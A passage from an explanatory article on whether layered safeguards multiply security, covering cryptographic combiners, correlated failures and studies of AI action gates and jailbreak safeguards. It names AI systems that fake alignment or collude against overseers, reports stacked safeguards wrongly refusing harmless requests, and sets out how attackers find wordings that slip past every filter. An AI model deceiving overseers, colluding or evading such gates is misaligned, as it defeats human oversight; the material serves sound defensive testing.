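attempts, rather than 2^160. Joining three 160-bit functions, all iterated, brings the cost to the order of 160² × 2^80, or about 2^95, while the product would be 2^240.

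The attack takes nearly the same amount of work even if the second function is perfectly random and independent of the first, because the first function lets the attacker save progress from block to block. Lucks (2004), in *Design Principles for Iterated Hash Functions*, proposed making the running value longer than the final fingerprint, so that each intermediate collision takes more work to find. Joux also checked several published schemes that seemed to depend on the flawed general idea and found that each had some feature that stopped the attack.

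### Puzzles whose difficulties multiply

Canetti, Halevi and Steiner (2005), in *Hardness amplification of weakly verifiable puzzles*, proved that an attacker's chances multiply for a broad class of problems. They call a puzzle "weakly verifiable" if the person who sets it can check answers quickly using secret information. One example is the CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to keep out automated programs. The website has the original letters and can check a guess, but a program can't easily check its own.

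If no efficient program can solve one such puzzle with probability above ε, then no efficient program can solve n of them together with probability above ε^n, apart from a negligible amount. If the limit is 10% for one puzzle, for example, it is one in a thousand for three. Results of this kind are known as direct product theorems. This one needs four conditions:

- The setter generates every puzzle independently, with fresh random choices.
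- The setter can generate puzzles and check answers quickly.
- The solver gets all the puzzles at once and has to answer every one correctly.
- The limit ε holds for every efficient program, including those that nobody has written yet.

The result is not obvious, because a program's mistakes on independent puzzles may not be independent. The program might get either every answer right or every answer wrong, and it would then solve all ten puzzles as often as it solves one.

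If no program can solve a single puzzle more than 10% of the time, then no program can solve pairs of puzzles 2% of the time. Suppose one did. If some particular first puzzle made it solve the second more than 10% of the time, anyone could put that first puzzle before a new one and beat the limit. Otherwise, the program gets the second puzzle right at most 10% of the time, whatever the first one is. Among the attempts where it gets the second right, it must also get the first right at least 0.02/0.10 = 20% of the time on average. Someone with one puzzle to solve could then put it first and pair it with home-made puzzles, whose answers they know, until the program gets a home-made one right. The program's answer to the real puzzle in that attempt would be correct about 20% of the time, which also breaks the limit.

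In the proof by Canetti and colleagues, these extra runs multiply the running time by a factor that includes 1/ε^(2n−1), which is 100,000 for three puzzles and a 10% limit. To use this proof to limit an attacker with one day of computing to about one success in a thousand, a designer would need the 10% limit to hold for attackers with at least 100,000 days.

The theorem is about an attacker's chance of success, not the number of guesses needed to succeed. Suppose an attacker has copies of three encrypted files, each with its own four-digit PIN, and can test guesses at home. A thousand guesses per file gives a 10% chance of opening each one and a 0.1% chance of opening all three. But 10,000 guesses per file, or 30,000 in total, will open them all. This is consistent with the theorem, because the 10% limit doesn't apply to an attacker who can make 10,000 guesses per file.

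Honest users' chances of passing each test multiply too. Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets (2007), in *Chernoff-type Direct Product Theorems*, point out that people often fail CAPTCHAs. If a person solves each one 90% of the time, a website that requires 20 correct answers out of 20 will turn away 88% of people. The remedy is to require fewer correct answers. If a program solves each CAPTCHA 30% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a website that requires 14 correct answers out of 20 will admit 99.8% of people and about one program in 3,800.

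Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that such thresholds also work against programs that coordinate their answers, but their guarantee is much looser. With the same success rate and threshold, it takes about 3,000 CAPTCHAs before their formula guarantees that the program succeeds at most one time in a thousand.

### When repeating a test adds nothing

Some tests involve more messages than a question and an answer. Canetti and colleagues report that Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor showed in 1997 that running many copies of a three-message protocol in parallel reduces a cheat's chance of success exponentially, but running many copies of a four-message protocol may not reduce that chance at all.

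A game with sealed envelopes shows how this can happen. An examiner seals a coin in an envelope, heads up or tails up, and gives it to a candidate. The candidate must reply with a coin sealed in their own envelope, and may not return the examiner's. The examiner then announces which way up the first coin was, and the candidate opens the reply. The candidate passes if the two coins match, which happens half the time.

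If two examiners run this test at the same time, the candidate can still pass both half of the time, not the quarter of the time the examiners might expect. To do this, the candidate gives each examiner the other's envelope. The candidate then passes both tests if the examiners happened to choose the same side, and fails both otherwise. This works even though the examiners chose independently and neither made a mistake.

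Even the positive result for three messages was weak at first. To reduce a cheat's chance of passing a test from 10% to one in a thousand, the 1997 bound requires about 1,100 copies of the test, while the newer theorem requires three. Canetti and colleagues also adapted the four-message example into a family of puzzles whose answers even the setter can't check efficiently. Solving many of these puzzles can be as easy as solving one.

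### What filters and approvers lack

A website draws new secret letters for every CAPTCHA and can check the response against them. An AI filter usually judges every request by the same learned rules. It also has no correct answer to check against, so it has to estimate whether a request is harmful, and the attacker chooses the wording with that estimate in mind.

The theorem also assumes that the solver gives a separate answer to each puzzle, so it doesn't cover layered filters, where one text has to get past every filter. Having to use one text could make an attack harder, if a wording that fools the input filter also confuses the model. It could also make the attack easier, if the same wording hides its purpose from both the filter and the model.

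The hardest condition to meet is the limit on the attacker. A filter's 1% pass rate holds for a particular collection of attacks, while ε has to hold for every attack that anyone with a given amount of computing power could devise. The pipeline that McKenzie and colleagues tested stopped one attack every time, but another attack designed specifically against it usually succeeded. The operator could not have estimated the second attack's success rate by squaring or cubing the first's.

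Human approvers can hold independent secrets. If three people each sign with their own key, an attacker must obtain all three keys or break the signature scheme to forge the approval. But the signers' judgement involves no secret, and the thieves who robbed Bybit deceived the signers instead of forging their signatures.

A requester who talks to several approvers can also play them off against each other, much as the candidate did with the envelopes. The requester might tell finance that the lawyers will check the contract, and tell the lawyers that finance has already looked into the supplier. A company can make this harder by giving every approver the same fixed document and collecting their decisions before any hears from the others. That removes the back-and-forth, but the value of ε is still unknown.

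### Two key exchanges at once

Before two computers can encrypt their traffic, they need to agree on a secret key over a connection that others may be recording. Classical methods for doing this rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Post-quantum methods rely on problems that should resist such a machine, but cryptographers have had less time to look for weaknesses in them. A hybrid key exchange runs one method of each kind and mixes the two secrets into one session key, so the session should stay secret if at least one of the methods remains unbroken.

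Maurer and Massey had similarly advised building encryption from several generators of secret bits, each based on a different design principle, so that the combination fails only if all the principles fail. They also proved that if the keys are independent, adding the outputs gives a sequence at least as hard to predict as the hardest one, even if nobody knows in advance which generator that is.

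A hybrid key exchange, which combines a classical method with a post-quantum one, is guaranteed to be as hard to break as the stronger method, but the difficulties don't multiply. An attacker who has recorded a session can break the classical exchange, keep its secret, and then start on the post-quantum one. If breaking them separately takes a and b steps, breaking the hybrid takes at most a + b, which is no more than twice the larger of the two. Two methods that each take 2^128 steps to break therefore take at most 2^129 together, rather than 2^256. The guarantee holds only if both computers insist on using both methods, since an attacker who can downgrade them to one has only that one to break.

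Designers accept the extra traffic and computing for a gain of at most one bit because they don't know which method will fail. Suppose they think each has a 5% chance of being broken by a new discovery within twenty years. If those discoveries are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. The chance could be much higher if one mathematical idea undermined both methods, or if the program that runs them had a bug.

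## Measuring whether layers miss the same attacks

A mild correlation of 0.2 between the two discoveries would raise the chance of losing both key exchanges from one in 400 to about one in 83. Gates have the same problem. If two gates each miss 1% of attacks, the share of attacks that get past both may be anything from zero to 1%, and nobody can calculate it from the separate miss rates alone.

### How correlation erodes the product

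For each attack, let M₁ be 1 if the first layer misses it and 0 if the layer catches it, and define M₂ in the same way for the second layer. The average of M₁ over all attacks is the miss rate p₁. The product M₁M₂ equals 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The correlation ρ compares that average with the product p₁p₂ and divides the difference by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), so

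ρ = (joint miss rate − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

and therefore

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

| Each layer misses | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.51% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.010% | 0.050% | 0.1% |

A small correlation between two layers' misses increases the share of attacks that get past both by a larger factor when the layers are better. At ρ = 0.1, two layers that each miss 10% of attacks let through about twice as many as they would if their misses were independent. For two layers that each miss 0.1%, the figure is about a hundred times as many.

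A correlation between two layers' misses that looks small can also mean complete overlap. If one layer misses 1% of attacks and the other misses 10%, the correlation ρ can't exceed about 0.30. It reaches that value when the weaker layer misses every attack the stronger one misses, and so adds no protection.

With three layers, even a full set of pairwise correlations doesn't determine how often all three miss the same attack. Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks and every pair is independent, so that any two both miss 1%. All three could still miss anywhere from 0% to 1% of attacks together, while multiplying their miss rates gives 0.1%. Measuring the joint miss rate of a whole stack therefore requires counting the attacks that every layer misses.

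### Attacks that are hard for every detector

Two teams can work independently and still build detectors that miss the same attacks. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), written for NASA, explains how this problem arises in computers that run several versions of a program and take a majority vote. Engineers could often multiply the failure rates of hardware parts to estimate the chance that they would all fail, because parts wear out separately, but programs fail because of design mistakes, and different programmers may make mistakes that show up on the same inputs.

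Their model carries over easily to detectors. Imagine all the detectors that competent teams might build for a given job, and let θ(x) be the share of them that would miss attack x. If a company picks two of these detectors at random, both miss attack x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the attacks gives

joint miss rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product that independence predicts. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if every attack is equally hard to detect. (Eckhardt and Lee's theorem allows exceptions that never come up in use.) Detectors can be poor and still fail independently, as they would if every attack had a 30% chance of getting past a randomly chosen detector.

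Suppose 90% of attacks are easy, with θ = 5%, and 10% are hard, with θ = 55%. The average miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%.

| Number of detectors | Joint miss rate if failures were independent | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.9% |

Each detector removes most of the easy attacks that reach it, so hard attacks make up a growing share of those that remain. Of the attacks that get past two detectors, 93% are hard, and a third detector misses about half of all the attacks that reach it.

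Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Detectors of type A then have one difficulty function and detectors of type B another, and the variance becomes a covariance:

joint miss rate = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance between two detectors' miss rates can be negative, in which case the pair misses fewer attacks than it would if their misses were independent. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of attack. Type A detectors miss 18% of the first kind and 2% of the second, and type B detectors do the reverse. Each type misses 10% overall, but a detector of each type together miss 0.18 × 0.02 = 0.36% of either kind, compared with the 1% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates. Two type A detectors would miss 1.64%. This is the best argument for combining different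 methods, though a designer can't know that two methods have opposite weaknesses without testing them on the same attacks.

### Five gates for an AI agent's actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran such a test on gates that inspect an AI agent's proposed actions before they run. One gate applied 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text. The other four were language models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Every gate could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review.

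The test used 1,119 labelled actions from three collections. Of these, 560 should have been blocked, 379 were harmless, and 180 deserved only a warning. Yang left the 180 out of the error rates. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the gates. The table shows how many of the 560 dangerous actions got past each combination of gates. An action counts as caught if a gate sent it for review.

| Gates | Joint miss rate if failures were independent | Measured joint miss rate |
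|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 1.8% | 7.7% |
| Opus and Sonnet | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Haiku, Opus and Sonnet | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| Rules and Haiku | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Rules and Opus | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Rules and Sonnet | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 actions, or 10.5%. They both missed 29 of the same actions, about five times as many as we would expect if their misses were independent (correlation ρ ≈ 0.43). Sonnet, added as a third judge, caught only 3 of those 29. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either Haiku or Opus, yet only 7 actions got past both the rules and Opus.

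Using judges from different companies didn't stop them from missing the same attacks. Yang tested a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, on two of the three collections. Its misses overlapped with the other judges' about as much as the Claude models' misses overlapped with each other. Yang also cites an earlier study of seven safeguards, which found correlations of 0.30 to 0.75.

### Converting a stack into equivalent layers

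Yang expresses the overlap as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", meaning the number of independent layers that would produce the measured joint miss rate. If n independent layers each miss a share g of attacks, they miss gⁿ together. Setting gⁿ equal to the measured rate and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For Haiku and Opus, g is 59/560 because both missed the same number, and the joint miss rate is 29/560:

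n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = (−2.961) / (−2.250) ≈ 1.32

Two judges were therefore equivalent to about one and a third independent ones. For the rules and Opus, n is 2.06. If a review counts as a miss, n is 1.22 to 1.44 for every pair of judges, 1.86 to 2.09 for the rules plus any one judge, and only 1.65 for all four judges together.

When layers differ greatly in quality, even complete overlap gives a score above 1. Suppose one layer misses 1% of attacks and another misses 50%, including everything the first one misses. The second layer adds nothing, but the pair scores ln(0.01) / ln(√(0.01 × 0.5)) ≈ 1.74. For this reason, Yang reports the lowest possible score next to each measured one.

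### Accuracy alone doesn't show what a layer adds

In Yang's data, adding the rules to three judges (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) would have caught more of the dangerous actions they all missed than adding GPT-5.5, even though the rules had a higher miss rate on their own. If reviews count as misses, the rules missed 13.9% of the dangerous actions and GPT-5.5 missed 9.8%. Of the 32 actions that all three judges missed, the rules caught 28 and GPT-5.5 caught 13.

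A layer can also improve without making the stack as a whole any safer. An extra package of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions on its own, yet it caught two or three of the actions that each group of three judges had missed.

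The results show that a low miss rate isn't enough to justify buying a gate. A buyer also needs to know what share of the attacks that get past the existing gates the new one would stop. The results cover only one package and one list, so better rules may still help in other cases.

### How far the figures carry

Miss rates and counts of shared misses can depend heavily on whether a tester counts escalating an action to a person as catching it. GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more than any other gate. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those escalations count as catches and 9.8% if they don't, and the number of actions that both it and Haiku missed rises from 6 to 31. Yang found that this choice reversed five conclusions, and each time, counting escalations as catches favored the judge that escalated most. Counting them as catches is right only if someone reviews the escalated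 actions and stops the dangerous ones. If a tired reviewer approved one in five of those dangerous actions, the true miss rate would fall between the two figures.

The rules also did much worse on unfamiliar material. They missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two of the collections. The developers had used one of these to tune the rules and the other to find gaps to patch. The rules missed 52.9% in the third collection, which covered cloud services and other areas that the default rules don't target. A gate with that miss rate lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two gates fail independently.

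On 558 risky pieces of code from another research team, every gate missed most cases. The rules' misses and a judge's were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, though they still overlapped less than the misses of two judges.

The study found no detectable correlation between the failures of the rules and those of the judges, but this doesn't prove that they fail independently. The 1.3% figure for the rules and Opus is based on seven actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang formally tested whether any dependence was small enough to ignore, and no pairing of the rules with a judge passed.

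The reason the judges' misses overlap is also uncertain. One explanation, from Eckhardt and Lee's model, is that some actions are harder for every judge. Yang estimated how much of the overlap this explains by grouping actions according to how many of the other gates missed them. His estimates ranged from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on which gates he used to judge difficulty and how he scored reviews. The rest could come from something the models share, such as similar training, or from difficulty that the method failed to capture. The cause matters to a designer because a differently trained judge might correct a weakness the models share, but wouldn't help with actions whose text leaves out the information needed to judge them.

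The overall pattern of overlap seems steadier than any single miss rate. Yang found that an older version of Opus had answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for the newer one. A repeat of the test kept each Claude judge on one version throughout, using the same Haiku as before but older versions of Sonnet and Opus. Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21 actions, compared with 95 for Sonnet 5, but the judges' misses still overlapped heavily with each other and not with those of the rules.

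### When shared errors help the defender

Shared errors are bad for a defender when an attack succeeds only if every layer fails. They are good for a defender when a single error is enough. For two gates,

chance that at least one fails = p₁ + p₂ − chance that both fail

so every attack added to the overlap reduces the total number of attacks that at least one gate misses. Suppose Haiku and Opus guarded two separate routes and an attacker could send the same action down both. At least one of them would miss 15.9% of the dangerous actions, compared with 20.0% if their errors were independent. Permission lists behave in the same way. Karunanithi's catalogues were less likely to contain a hole when the mistakes clustered by author.

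The rate of false alarms also depends on whether the filters make the same mistakes, because any one filter can block a harmless request. If two filters each block 2% of harmless requests, together they block 2% when their mistakes are identical and almost 4% when their mistakes are independent. Two filters built on different methods may therefore stop more attacks together but also block more harmless requests.

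### Seven alignment techniques compared by argument

For some safety methods, nobody has a set of labelled failures to count. Dung and Mai examined whether techniques for making AI systems behave safely would fail under the same conditions, including conditions that haven't yet arisen. They compared seven techniques by reasoning about each one, so their table records judgements rather than measurements.

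They considered seven general failure modes:

- Developers won't or can't pay the cost of safety.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Systems learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Narrow training on something like insecure code makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Checking a piece of work turns out to be no easier than doing it.
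- Systems carry the lessons of safety training into new situations in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Failure modes that apply, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the better ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, guided by written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
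| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Engineers adjust the model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger one on the results | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

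Any one of five failure modes could defeat all three of the techniques that fit most easily into current training (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training). Dung and Mai think debate can expose a system that is only pretending to be aligned, so adding it reduces the shared failure modes to four. Adding representation engineering as well leaves only dangerous generalisation from safety training. Dung and Mai conclude that combining debate with representation engineering deserves more research, though they note that nobody has shown that debate works in a highly capable general-purpose system.

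The table can't supply a value of ρ, because a mark means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under some condition, and two techniques with the same mark might still fail on different occasions. Some entries are also debatable. For example, the table doesn't mark iterated amplification as prone to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write that AI systems working on separate parts of a task may be prone to both. They call their analysis highly exploratory, and it is most useful as a list of shared weaknesses to test.

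### Counting distinct flaws on the easiest route

Network engineers have a more exact way of counting without probabilities. A zero-day flaw is one that the defender doesn't yet know about, so nobody can say how likely it is to exist. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013), in *k-Zero Day Safety*, suggest counting how many different flaws of this kind an attacker would need. The number k is the smallest count on any route:

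k = min over all routes of (the number of distinct unknown flaws the route requires)

In their example, an outsider wants full control of an inner machine. A firewall blocks outside connections to that machine, but the outsider can reach another machine, which runs a website and accepts remote logins. Both machines use the same login program, and neither has any known flaws.

| Route to the inner machine | Unknown flaws needed | Distinct flaws |
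|---|---|---|
| Through the website, then the inner machine's login | website, login program | 2 |
| Through the outer machine's login, then the inner machine's login | login program, used twice | 1 |
| Past the firewall, then the inner machine's login | firewall, login program | 2 |

Every route has two barriers, but a single flaw in the login program opens both machines, so k = 1. Wang and colleagues raise k to 2 by letting only approved addresses use the outer machine's login, which forces the attacker to find a flaw in that restriction as well. Running a different login program on the inner machine would also give k = 2. Doing both would still leave k at 2, because the route through the website needs only two flaws.

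The count treats every unknown flaw as equally hard to find, so a flaw in a badly written website counts as much as one in a carefully tested firewall. It also relies on the analyst to notice what the layers share. Two login programs from different companies may contain the same borrowed code, and an analyst who misses this will count one flaw as two.

Finding k exactly is NP-hard in general, though Wang and colleagues give a method for checking fairly quickly whether k reaches a small fixed target. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues note in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that this method assumes a complete map of the possible attacks. Even so, k describes the easiest route, which a correlation can't show because it averages over attacks.

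### An opponent who looks for the shared gap

Foom, an online magazine, published an article about Dung and Mai's work. One reader objected that correlations between failures don't matter against an intelligent adversary, who can make failures happen together that would normally happen separately. A reply, apparently from the article's writer, accepted the criticism.

The objection is right that a correlation measured on a fixed set of attacks doesn't limit what an adversary can do. In the example with easy and hard attacks, 3.3% of all attacks got past both detectors, and the detectors' failures had a correlation of 0.25. An attacker who sends only hard attacks gets past both 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 30% of the time, about nine times as often. Yet the correlation falls to zero, because those attacks are all equally hard and the detectors fail independently on them.

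The defender is even worse off when each of two filters always gives the same verdict on the same text, because the attacker needs to find only one text that both let through. Yang accepts that this applies to his own results. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them and then has only the judge to beat, so Yang warns operators not to treat a score near 2 as protection against an attack aimed at the actions that both gates miss.

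Correlations still matter, despite the objection, because an adaptive attacker can always fall back on ordinary attacks. A high joint miss rate on ordinary attacks is therefore enough to reject a pair of gates. If an attacker keeps drawing fresh actions from a supply like Yang's, one will get past both Haiku and Opus after about 19 attempts on average, while multiplying their miss rates would give about 90. Getting past both the rules and Opus would take about 80. These figures overstate how many attempts a clever attacker would need, but 19 is already low enough to act on.

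Many harmful actions also come from agents that make mistakes or from people who copy an old attack without adapting it, and average rates are useful for estimating these risks. Reasoning about probabilities still makes sense with a clever attacker, because the defender doesn't know in advance what the attacker knows or will try. In *Redundancy and diversity in security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) defend a probabilistic approach to security and argue that some basic lessons from reliability carry over. Dung and Mai's list already includes deception and collusion, in which the AI systems themselves work against the people overseeing them.

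An ordinary test also produces a list of the attacks that every gate missed, so engineers can study them and fix the gaps before an attacker finds them. Yang recommends choosing gates that work in different ways and then measuring the assembled stack. Since adaptive attacks take more effort, a designer can use the ordinary test to rule out pairs of gates that miss many of the same attacks and save the adaptive attacks for the remaining combinations.

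## Testing the assembled system

Testing a whole system takes far more trials than testing its layers separately and multiplying the results, but multiplying is valid only if the layers fail independently. If each of three layers stops all 300 attacks in its own test, each probably lets through no more than about 1% of attacks. Multiplying those figures gives one in a million after only 900 trials. Supporting the same claim by attacking all three layers together would take about three million trials without a successful attack.

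Testing each layer separately works only if the separate results determine the combined one. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) examined whether they do for seven safeguards around two open-weight language models, which anyone can download.

### Three measurements that can disagree

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions about a pair of safeguards:

- If an attacker works on each safeguard separately, do the same harmful requests get past both?
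- If both safeguards receive the same text, do they both let it through?
- If an attacker works on the whole pipeline, how often does the attack succeed?

An attacker can word one harmful request in many ways, and a wording that beats one safeguard may fail against another. So a request can get past each safeguard in separate attacks even though no single wording gets past both. The joint miss rate measures how often a given text gets past both safeguards, but an operator facing an adaptive attacker needs to know whether the attacker can find any wording that does.

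Three made-up pairs of filters show how far the answers can differ. A tester tries 20 harmful requests against each pair.

| Pair of filters | Requests that get past both in separate attacks | Texts from those attacks that pass both filters | Requests that get past the pair when attacked together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite limits on length | 20 | none | 0 |
| Different lists of banned words | 20 | none | 20 |
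| Two copies of one filter | about 5 | every text that passes either | about 10 |

In the first pair, one filter blocks messages longer than 50 words and the other blocks messages shorter than 100. Any request can get past either filter at the right length, but no message can satisfy both. (Honest users couldn't get a message through either.)

In the second pair, an attacker who avoids the words on one list happens to use words on the other, so no text from the separate attacks passes both filters, as with the first pair. But an attacker who works against both lists together can avoid all the banned words and get every request through. The first two measurements are the same for both pairs, but the third is 0 for the first pair and 20 for the second.

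With the third pair of filters, the attacker's search succeeds on a random half of the 20 requests each time, so two separate searches both succeed on about 20 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 5 requests. A tester might conclude that the filters fail independently, although they give the same verdict on every text.

### Seven safeguards around a small model

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran most of their tests on Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023 with weak safety training. They chose a weak model because nobody can measure whether safeguards fail together if they hardly ever fail. The attacker was a program that had information about which safeguard it faced and searched for a way to get each of 100 harmful requests answered. They ran each search three times from different random starts, for 300 attempts per safeguard. They later repeated the tests with a second program that used a different search method.

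| Safeguard | How it works | Success of first attack | Success of second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model relies on its own training | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | A separate language model checks the request and the answer | 3% | 19% |
| Vote over altered copies | The model answers several slightly changed copies of the request, and the majority decides | 65% | 19% |
| Likelihood filter | A program blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% |
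| Middle probe | A classifier reads the model's internal activity partway through its processing | 73% | 21% |
| Anomaly filter | A program looks for odd surface features in the text | 74% | 24% |
| Early probe | A classifier reads the model's activity near the start of its processing | 75% | 21% |
| Refusal prompt | Standing instructions encourage the model to refuse | 75% | 7% |

Before comparing safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the first attack three times against the unprotected model to see how closely the lists of successful requests agreed. The average correlation between two runs was 0.62. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, and the highest exceeded the unprotected average by only 0.026. The three correlations between unprotected runs differed by as much as 0.094, so the data can't distinguish the correlation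 for any of these pairs from those found without safeguards.

The safeguards don't fail independently, which would put the correlations near zero, but most of their agreement would have been there anyway, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation fell by 71%. This is the variation in difficulty from Eckhardt and Lee's model, but much of it seems to come from the model behind the safeguards.

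Every safeguard then received the same 800 attack texts. The likelihood filter and the early probe agreed perfectly, with a correlation of 1, because neither blocked any of the texts and both passed on the model's own answers.

A high block rate can be just as misleading. On the second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, the middle probe blocked 64% of the shared texts, yet the results with and without it had a correlation of 0.965. Nearly all the texts it blocked would have failed anyway. Sending the same texts to the unprotected model reveals both problems and takes little effort compared with the search that produced the texts.

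### What the full stack added

The first attack succeeded in 7 of 300 attempts (2.3%) against all seven safeguards and in 9 (3.0%) against the guard model alone. That difference is far too small to show that the other six safeguards helped. Without the guard model, those six together let through 57% of attempts, compared with 65% for the best of them alone.

Multiplying the attack success rates for the six weaker safeguards gives about 14%, far below the measured 57%. Most of that error comes from the model's own refusals, which are part of every rate, so multiplying counts them six times. Counting them once gives about 64%. But most of these safeguards did almost nothing, so the corrected estimate had little room for error.

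Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried a more careful shortcut, counting only the requests that had got past all six safeguards in separate attacks. This predicted that 47% of requests would get past the full stack, which was ten points too low. For four pairs of safeguards, the same method's predictions were seven to nine points too low. They conclude that separate tests overstate a stack's security, and they attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards.

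Luck in the search probably explains much of it. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, so the share on which both succeed is

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

Requiring two separate successes therefore lowers the figure by seven points even when there are no safeguards to interact. Under either explanation, the practical advice is to attack the whole pipeline, because the tester then doesn't have to correct for either effect.

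The second attack changed the ranking of the safeguards. It examined about 24 candidate texts per request, compared with 720 for the first attack, and it did worse against every safeguard except the guard model. Against the guard model, it succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first attack. Its success rate with no safeguard was only 22%, so the guard model seems to have removed little of the threat. (This comparison slightly understates the guard model's effect, because attacks on a protected system got some extra searching.) The refusal prompt, which had done nothing against the first attack, cut the second attack's success rate to 7%. An operator who had tried only the first attack might have kept the guard model and dropped the refusal prompt.

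The assembled safeguards also refused honest users more often than the separate tests suggested. The researchers used 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, and the unprotected model refused 8 of them. Tested one at a time, the safeguards refused 60 between them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Some safeguards alter the model's instructions or the text it receives, and together they can cause refusals that none of them would cause alone. The guard model alone refused 26, so adding the other six safeguards more than tripled the wrongful refusals without measurably improving security.

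The study is better evidence about testing methods than about how today's commercial safeguards would perform, so its figures shouldn't guide anyone's choice of product. Both models are small and date from 2023, each attack used a single message rather than a conversation, and an automated grader decided which answers were harmful. When one of the researchers relabelled a sample of answers, attack success rates rose by up to six points, but still no pair of safeguards stood out from the unprotected model. On Llama-2, the first attack succeeded so rarely that several comparisons were too noisy to use.

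### Running the test

A tester who wants to know what an attacker can do to a complete system could follow these steps:

1. Write down what the attacker knows and how many attempts, hours and accounts they may use. Keep these the same for every comparison.
2. Attack the system that users will meet, with every layer running in its real order and every route open.
3. Remove one layer and let the attacker start again with the same budget. Put the layer back before removing the next.
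4. Repeat the work with a different kind of attack, and run each attack several times from a fresh start.
5. Send the same harmless requests through every version of the system.
6. Report how much effort the attacks took as well as how often they succeeded.

A safeguard can look harmful when the attacker searches more extensively against it than against the unprotected model. On Llama-2, the first attack succeeded 15% of the time against the unprotected model and 50% against the vote over altered copies. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed sent a set of the texts found against the vote to the unprotected model, 42% worked there too. Most of the apparent damage therefore came from the search, which had found stronger texts.

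Deciding what the attacker in a test should know is harder. For tests of its protections against biological misuse, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, access to prototypes of its safeguards and to the reasoning of its monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine parts of the system. Few outsiders start with this much help, so such a test may understate the effort they would need. But it prevents the operator from mistaking a defence that attackers don't yet understand for a strong one.

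Testing a system with some layers turned off helps find weaknesses, but the result describes only the part tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals), up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests leave out the classifiers and other safeguards around the model, and OpenAI states that they measure only one layer. The improvement is valuable, but it doesn't show how likely an attack on the whole service is to succeed.

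Removing layers one at a time can also mislead. Suppose two filters each stop 99% of attacks and miss the same ones. Removing either lets no more attacks through, so a careless reader might conclude that the system needs neither. The tester should therefore also remove both filters in any pair that might stop the same attacks. A system with seven layers has 21 pairs, which is manageable, while testing every combination would take 128 rounds.

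Each time testers remove a layer, they must let the attacker change tactics. Replaying old attacks shows only whether that layer was stopping those particular attacks. A new search can find attacks that the layer had made impossible, so nobody would have recorded them.

### What no successes can prove

On Llama-2, the full stack stopped all 300 attempts. It also refused all 500 harmless requests that Alotaibi and Ahmed sent it, so it was hardly a usable system, but the zero raises a general problem. If an attack really succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N. A cautious tester looks for the largest p that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time:

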